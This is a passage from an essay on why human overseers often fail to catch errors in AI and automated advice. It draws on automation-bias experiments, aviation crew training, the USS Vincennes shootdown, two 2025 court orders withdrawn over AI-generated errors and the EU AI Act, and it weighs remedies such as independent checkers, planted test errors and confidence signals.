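People can fail to correct each other even when nobody is afraid to speak, particularly if they all rely on the same machine. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which students worked alone on a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that their other instruments were always right, but they followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. They also missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.2 of the same events.

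At that rate, someone working alone would miss about 41% of the unannounced events. Two such people should together miss about 17%, if they noticed events independently and each spoke up.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to announce, and as likely to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Either both members tended to miss the same things, or one noticed and the crew still didn't act. Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions that people followed, but not the number of events they missed.

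The experiment compared one person with two. It didn't compare a pair of equals with a boss and a subordinate, so it can't show whether rank makes the problem worse. But it does weaken the assumption that two analysts in the room give the head of lending two extra checks. If the analysts prepared the file from the system's own summary, they probably missed whatever the summary left out. Their silence should then reassure the head even less than the earlier calculation suggests.

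### What crew training changed

According to *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment*, NASA researchers found by the late 1970s that failures of leadership and communication contributed to several jet accidents. Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains crews to draw on everyone's knowledge and teaches junior pilots to question a captain's decisions. Shively, Lachter and colleagues write that other industries have since adopted it, most notably medicine.

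The training gave first officers a recognised duty to object and let them practise objecting. The NTSB wanted airlines to go further and have the flying pilot make deliberate mistakes in the simulator, so that the other pilot could practise challenging them. It acknowledged that pilots might pick up bad habits this way but thought the practice was worth the risk.

It is harder to say how much the training improved safety. The NTSB wrote in 1994 that the training had "likely" improved the performance of many crews, but gave no measurements. It also quoted research-based guidance from the US aviation regulator that pilots' attitudes improve after a first course but tend to slip back without regular refreshers. A pilot who agrees in a questionnaire that first officers should speak up may still say nothing when a captain is about to land badly.

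Accident figures don't settle the matter either. The passenger death rate on American airlines fell by more than half between the 1970s and the late 1980s, when the training was still voluntary, but many other things about flying also changed. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, looked at major-airline accidents from 1983 to 1995 that pilots had helped to cause. It judged that the pilots hadn't correctly used the principles of crew resource management in at least a third of them.

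One of those accidents was the 1994 crash in Charlotte, North Carolina, which killed 37 people. After a sudden change in the wind, the captain gave the first officer a wrong order, and the first officer didn't question it. Cases like this are a good reason to want the training, but they can't show how many crashes it prevented.

### Iran Air Flight 655

Subordinates who do speak up can be wrong. On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and displayed information about them, but the crew had to decide what kind of aircraft they were. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the system's data were accurate and showed the airliner climbing. But the crew told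 the captain that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up.

Shortly after the airliner took off, a crew member identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification. Another crew member then reported several times that the aircraft was losing height, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The captain's air-defence adviser passed these reports on without looking at the display directly in front of him, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. He later told investigators that he "had no reason to doubt" the people who made the reports.

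Medical experts who assisted the investigation suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure they know what is happening reject information that doesn't fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a simpler mistake that may have contributed. The captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, but the computer had since given that number to a US Navy jet elsewhere. The crew correctly told him that the jet was descending, so the system's labels could mislead the people using it even though the radar data were right.

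The captain's power doesn't explain much of this. His adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but the captain held off because the ship had detected no electronic signals from a fighter. He was also fighting several small boats and had less than a minute for the final decision. He relied on his most experienced air-defence officer, as most people would want a busy commander to do.

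The captain of the nearby USS Sides had concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, but he didn't say so because he assumed that Aegis was giving the Vincennes a better picture than his own radar. The captain of the Vincennes had tactical command of the Sides that morning, so rank may have played some part. But the reason given in the Navy's account is that the captain of the Sides deferred to a machine whose display he couldn't see. An analyst who assumes the bank's system has access to better records might keep quiet for the same reason.

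Nobody knows whether reporting the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. The general who first reviewed the investigation thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it probably made no difference, because the aircraft was still approaching, hadn't answered warnings and could have attacked from its true height.

Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, although the investigation couldn't establish whether they had each concluded this independently. Encouraging the crew to speak more freely wouldn't have corrected their report, because they were already speaking loudly and someone needed to compare what they were saying with the display.

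### Two court orders with AI-generated errors

In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained errors after their staff had used AI. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi withdrew a temporary restraining order that referred to allegations, parties and declarations that didn't exist, according to the ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled, withdrawn*. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case. In a letter to Neals, Senator Charles Grassley listed the errors that the defendants' lawyers had reported, including quotations that didn't appear in the cited decisions and descriptions of cases that gave the opposite of the actual outcome.

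Both judges explained what had happened in letters that October. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Neals (2025) wrote that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Each judge said drafts normally went through several levels of review, but an early draft had gone onto the court's record without that review. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight".

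Review failed in both cases, but the cases don't show that power caused the failure. In their letters, neither judge mentions ignoring a warning or having a clerk who was afraid to raise doubts. Someone can post the wrong draft in an office where everybody is equal. The judges also wrote these accounts themselves, and didn't say who posted the drafts or whether they had read them first.

In *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley argued that it didn't matter which staff member made the errors, because judges issue orders in their own names. That is a fair view of who should answer for an order, but it doesn't identify what went wrong with the checking.

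The intern withheld the fact that there was any AI output to check, whereas the bank's analyst withheld a doubt about the system's output. Neals had banned generative AI for research and drafting, but had told staff only verbally. He has since put the ban in writing. A clearer rule may prevent some misuse, but it could also make junior people more reluctant to tell someone who can affect their career that they broke it.

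Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently before it reaches him, with printed copies of the cited cases attached to the final version. The printed copies may matter as much as the second clerk, because an invented quotation is easy to miss in the draft alone but will be missing from the original case when a reviewer looks for it there.

In both cases, the defendants' lawyers pointed out the errors. Lawyers also have reason to be careful not to annoy a judge who will decide their case, but these lawyers had clients to protect and a formal way to object that everyone in court would recognise as part of their job.

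## Who should check and who should approve

In both court cases, lawyers found errors that the judges had missed, but only the judges could withdraw the orders. AI oversight can also separate the people who notice errors from those who can act on them. An analyst may notice that a recommendation is wrong but have no authority to stop it. The head of lending has that authority, but may feel too sure to look closely, have no time to look, or never hear what the analyst noticed.

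The seriousness of this dilemma depends on how much authority an overseer needs. The bank could let the analyst put any recommendation on hold without giving her a say in anybody's pay or career, and there is little reason to think this would make her feel like a boss. Final decisions are harder to separate from power over careers, because organisations usually leave them to people who have that power.

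### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human overseers to have authority, but it also addresses the risk that they will trust a system too much. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that develop high-risk AI systems, called providers, must design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias.

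The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Its second paragraph requires them to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither article requires the overseer to be senior, and Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources. A bank could therefore have an analyst check the files and the head of lending make the final decision.

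Organisations may treat rank as proof of oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show that the head of lending has authority over loans, but not that they can recognise a miscounted repayment or have six minutes to look for one.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A manager who countersigns a colleague's check without looking at the images hasn't verified the match separately. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, even though a false match in those settings could lead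 to someone being detained.

As of December 2026, these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, essential services and justice. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment also softened a separate duty, so organisations must now support the development of their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

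In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act's provision on automation bias places the explicit duty on providers, although deployers control many of the causes, including workload. The company that sold the bank its screening system can put a warning on the screen, but it can't shorten the head's queue or make the analysts less afraid to disagree. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together, so that deployers share the duty.

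They also expect some providers to treat the duty as a requirement to tell overseers that the bias exists. An experiment in Skitka's report, with 144 students, suggests that explaining the bias helps, but only partly. Students who had learned that they could check an automated aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those who had learned that they must check followed 3.31, and those who had also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59. Only this last group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no detectable difference.

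The students who knew about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. And as the trial in Pakistan showed, wrong advice can mislead physicians even after 20 hours of training on AI.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and this matters for overseers who have power. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against it could lead people to discount AI outputs too much. They suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate wrongly rejecting AI outputs more readily than wrongly accepting them. If so, a head of lending who overrules half of the system's sound recommendations could look like an exemplary overseer, even while harming the rejected applicants and the bank.

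Proving that an overseer relied too much on the system would also be hard, because a single decision rarely reveals a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine overseers' working conditions, including the time stamps on their decisions.

EU data protection law may offer a more direct test. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on an automated score, even when a person has the formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still count as automated when the AI Act's oversight rules have been followed. So if a head of lending signs whatever the system recommends, the signature may give the bank less legal protection than it appears to.

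### The case for a senior approver

One good reason to want a senior person's signature is that somebody has to answer for the decision, as Senator Grassley argued about the withdrawn court orders. If an analyst, a software supplier and a risk committee each handled part of the builder's application, each can blame the others for the refusal. A senior approver can also deal with the cause of an error. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system when they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create certain risks, and an analyst can't normally switch off the bank's lending software.

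Legitimacy is another reason. People may find it easier to accept a refusal from someone whose office entitles them to decide and who answers to a board or a minister. There is some evidence that the public wants a human in this position. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave citizens descriptions of AI-supported public-sector decisions, and the citizens considered humans more legitimate than AI systems in the role of demanding an account of those decisions. But an experienced mid-ranking official is human too, so the result doesn't show that the approver must be senior.

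Senior people may also see consequences that the file leaves out. Forty loans to builders might each look sound, yet together expose the bank to heavy losses in a housing slump. An analyst who reads one file at a time can't see that risk. Virginia's sentencing judges may likewise have taken a broader view when they departed from a risk score to show mercy to young offenders.

Finally, a senior official whose job is secure is in a better position to refuse the AI's advice when other people want it accepted. A sales director may want the loan approved, or a minister may want the new system to look successful. The immigration officers in Hausman's study almost never overrode a recommendation to detain someone, perhaps because they answered to supervisors.

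Most of these arguments concern who should make the final decision, and they would hold even if the senior person were poor at finding errors. The exception is the argument that the senior person sees the wider stakes, because this helps them catch a kind of mistake that a careful reader of files would miss. The senior person therefore has that kind of mistake to check for, rather than errors in the repayment history.

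### A separate checker who reports first

The most direct way out of the dilemma is to divide the work. A checker with time and recent practice compares the AI's output with the evidence and writes a report of any errors. The approver reads the report before seeing the output, then decides whether to approve it.

An example with invented figures shows what this could achieve. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A senior approver working alone catches 40% of the errors, while an independent checker catches 60%.

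| Arrangement | Errors the checker catches | Further errors the approver catches | Wrong outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver alone | – | 20 | 30 |
| Checker first, then approver checks the rest | 30 | 8 | 12 |
| Checker first, approver merely defers | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Checker first, approver checks the rest but dismisses half of the correct warnings | 30, of which 15 pass anyway | 8 | 27 |

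An approver who simply defers to a good checker still lets fewer errors through than one who checks alone, which is reassuring because many busy approvers will defer. But the arrangement nearly stops working when the approver ignores the checker. The experiments on power are a reason to worry about this, since most of them tested advice from other people. Dividing the work may reduce the risk that a senior person misjudges a machine, but leave the risk that they discount a colleague's advice.

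The figure of 12 also assumes that the approver finds the errors the checker missed at the same rate as any others. If the missed errors are the hardest to find, the approver may find none of them, and all 20 will pass.

False alarms can make the approver's job harder. If the checker wrongly flags 10% of the 950 sound outputs, the approver will receive 95 mistaken warnings and 30 correct ones. About three in four warnings will be wrong, and even a modest approver might start to dismiss them. The checker therefore has to give the evidence for each warning, such as the line in the credit record that shows the early repayment. At six minutes each, checking all 1,000 outputs would take 100 hours.

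No experiment appears to have compared this arrangement with a senior approver working alone. In the closest evidence, Skitka's experiment, two-person crews did no better than people working alone. But both crew members watched the same display at the same time, and the second also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. A checker who works alone and signs a separate report might do better.

Shared responsibility may reduce effort. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. Managers may also make less effort when they expect somebody else to check. This could explain why some managers studied by Wiles and colleagues asked for more reviews of an "AI employee's" drafts but caught fewer of the errors themselves.

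The evidence is stronger for controlling what the approver sees first. *First Impressions* (2026) studied shoppers who read AI summaries of product reviews. The summaries influenced shoppers most when they came first, and much less when shoppers had already read other customers' reviews. Reading a checker's report first might likewise weaken the AI's influence on an approver. But the report would then gain that influence, so a careless checker could mislead the approver just as easily as the AI could.

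### Recording one's own judgment before seeing the AI's

Overseers can also protect themselves from the AI's influence by writing down their own answer before they see its recommendation. They can then compare the two, and an auditor can use the record to tell over-reliance from under-reliance.

The best evidence comes from Swaroop and colleagues' experiment about imaginary aliens. Answering first lowered over-reliance by 15 percentage points among people with a timer, but by only 5 points among those without one.

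People can still learn from an AI after answering alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model. Their accuracy was 70.8% without it and 82.6% with it, and changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by nearly five to one. These results compare the physicians' aided and unaided answers, so they don't show whether answering first made the physicians check the model more carefully.

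This remedy could backfire with powerful people. Asking the head of lending to record a judgment first would recreate the conditions of the advice experiments, where people had their own answer to defend and power made them give less weight to anyone else's.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much confidence matters, based on 206 occasions on which 27 people's first answers differed from the AI's. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 42%. For example, a 50% chance of switching would drop to 37% if the person were one point more confident. The analysis took account of whether the person and the AI were right, so greater accuracy doesn't explain the difference. But the researchers planned the analysis only after the experiment, and people who feel confident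 may also differ in other ways.

This suggests using the method mainly with the checker. A first answer protects the checker from the AI's influence, and the checker has less standing to lose by changing it. But forming a first answer takes nearly as long as doing the work without AI, so a bank that bought its system to save time might reserve the method for large loans or a random sample of files.

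### Letting the leader speak last

If the head of lending speaks last, the analyst can mention the repayment before it becomes an objection to the boss.

Researchers don't appear to have tested this on teams that check AI advice. The closest evidence comes from the finance-chief experiment by Tost and colleagues, in which teams with powerful leaders seemed to do better if the leader had read a reminder that each member had something unique to contribute. But that evidence was weak, and nobody controlled the speaking order.

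Having the head wait to speak may achieve little if the analysts already know what the head thinks. They may remember the last three refusals, or hear a preference in the way the head asks a question. They may also all start from the AI's recommendation, because it came before any of them spoke. It would help with both problems if each analyst wrote a note before the meeting and before seeing the others' notes. The head could then ask about the notes without revealing an opinion.

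When the leader is the real expert, holding back can deprive the analysts of facts they need. A leader who knows that a particular builder has just lost its largest customer should tell them early, but can wait to give an opinion on the loan.

### Having to justify the process

A person who expects to explain how they reached a decision has a reason to look at the evidence. Explaining how they decided is different from answering for the result. The head of lending can't know today whether the builder will repay, but can say whether anyone compared the system's summary with the credit record.

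Research on accountability and automation has mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both are accountability for performing well, which isn't quite the same as having to justify each step.

Accountability may have less influence on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation could lead them into error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Reminding people of their responsibility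 doesn't seem to be enough either. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that stressing to users of a hiring tool that the final decision was theirs didn't help.

Accountability can even make an algorithm more attractive. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked people to estimate the value of a house. Some were deciding whether to sell it, and others were reporting the value on a loan application that somebody else would review. When participants didn't know how accurate the adviser was, those reporting the value relied on an algorithm more than those deciding whether to sell did. In a further experiment, participants who aimed to be objective preferred the algorithm to a human adviser more strongly than those who aimed to be accurate, which suggests a reason for the difference.

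An organisation could therefore make things worse by asking for reasons only when someone overrules the system, because accepting a recommendation would then take less effort. Some of the managers studied by Aschauer and colleagues faced a similar arrangement, and they corrected a human expert's poor forecast less when they could avoid writing a justification by leaving it unchanged.

A better rule would require the same short account either way, stating which records the overseer opened, what would have changed the decision and how the overseer dealt with each of the checker's warnings. Someone with the standing to question the head of lending would have to read these accounts, or the head would soon be pasting in the same text every time. De Wit and colleagues found that leaders took more advice when they saw their power as a responsibility, which gives some reason to hope that the wording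 of the duty matters too.

### Planting known errors

None of these arrangements measures how many errors an overseer misses. An organisation can measure this by slipping outputs it knows to be wrong into the ordinary queue and counting how many the overseer catches. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* recommends this as a direct test of whether oversight works, and notes that people may behave differently if they know they are being tested. Hidden tests are therefore more reliable, though harder to run.

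Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of how many a checker catches. If the head of lending catches eight out of 20, the measured rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. If she or he catches 40 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 30% to 50%. A bank that planted one error each working day would need about five months to reach 100.

A test must also count how many sound recommendations the overseer rejects, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The planted errors must resemble real ones too. If most of them are extra zeros in the loan amount, a high score doesn't show whether the overseer would catch miscounted repayments.

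ThinkTech offers no data on whether such tests improve checking, but there are two indirect reasons to think they might. In the medical studies, experienced people checked best when the AI was often wrong, so more frequent errors could keep overseers alert. Prompt feedback should also help. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who received feedback and payment for correct answers rejected about twice as much wrong advice as the others, although the effect of feedback can't be separated from that of payment.

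The bank would need a reliable way to remove every planted error before it reached a customer. Hidden tests could also damage trust, especially if managers used them only on junior staff. The most important test results would be those of the head of lending, who is probably also the hardest person to persuade to take part.

Regulators could use the same method. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier call experimental testing a potential "gold standard" but doubt that European lawmakers will require it for every high-risk system, because of the cost. A checklist could show that the bank has an overseer with a title and a training certificate, but not whether that person catches 60% of errors or none.

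### Confidence signals beside each recommendation

Showing how confident an AI is could help an overseer decide what to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a traffic-light signal designed for a randomised trial with 72 physicians. One group saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a coloured signal for each recommendation. The other group saw only the recommendations. According to the trial record on Syfrah (2026), the signal is red when the average confidence of several combined AI assessments is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange from that accuracy up to 100%, and green only when all the assessments agree.

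A green light would be dangerous when the whole ensemble makes the same mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, two AI advisers misled teams far more often when both gave the same wrong answer. If the bank's system always misreads early repayments in the same way, it will assign high confidence to those misreadings.

Signals that make advice look well supported can also weaken scrutiny. The study of 46 physicians compared how they responded to the language model's advice with and without a supporting citation. The figures cover cases where the physician and the model had given different answers.

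| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the model's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Switched to the model's wrong answer | 8% | 65% |
| Gap | 26 points | 12 points |
| d′ | 0.99 | 0.35 |

When advice came with a citation, physicians accepted far more of the good advice, but their acceptance of bad advice rose even more. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad, as well as easier to convince. However, the physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, and those the model had already persuaded may have judged more generously. The comparison also rests on only 215 disagreements, split among four groups.

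A general accuracy figure has a different weakness, which is that its effect depends on the task and may also depend on how powerful the person reading it is. Aghazadeh and colleagues found that stating a high but imperfect accuracy rate made people rely more on a human adviser. It also made people rely more on an algorithm when they were deciding whether to sell a house, but this effect was smaller when they were preparing a report for someone else to review. In the experiments by Tost and colleagues, powerful students ignored expert and average advisers at similar rates, even though they had read which advisers were experts. If senior overseers behave the same way, information about an adviser's quality will influence them less than other people, even though they need it more.

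Showing the parts of a judgment may be more useful than showing how confident the system is. BrainFacts reports that users of a hiring tool did better when they saw ratings on several factors instead of one overall score. On the bank's screen, the analyst could check a line reading "missed payments: 1" against the credit record, but not an overall risk score of 71. The extra detail takes longer to read, and a busy approver may look only at the overall score.

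### Which arrangements have been tested on people with real power

Few of these remedies have been tested on people with power over others. Most of the data on second crew members and on answering first come from students and online participants. Nobody appears to have tested planted errors or speaking last on senior overseers of AI.

Accountability has the best record in this respect. Mosier and colleagues studied working pilots, and Aschauer and colleagues studied 143 managers, though what the latter varied was whether the managers could shift the blame. De Wit and colleagues tested the idea of power as a responsibility on people in positions of power, but only with correct advice from human experts. The physicians in the studies of citations and traffic lights have real authority over patients' care, but they took part as individuals, with no subordinates present and no control over a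 colleague's career.

None of these studies compared people with more and less power, so a remedy that works for physicians or pilots in general might work less well for the most powerful among them. An organisation could run a test on its own files. The bank could send a random half of its recommendations through a separate checker and the rest straight to the head of lending, with the same number of planted errors in each half. After a few months it would know how many errors each route let through, how many sound loans each blocked, and how often the head dismissed a correct warning.
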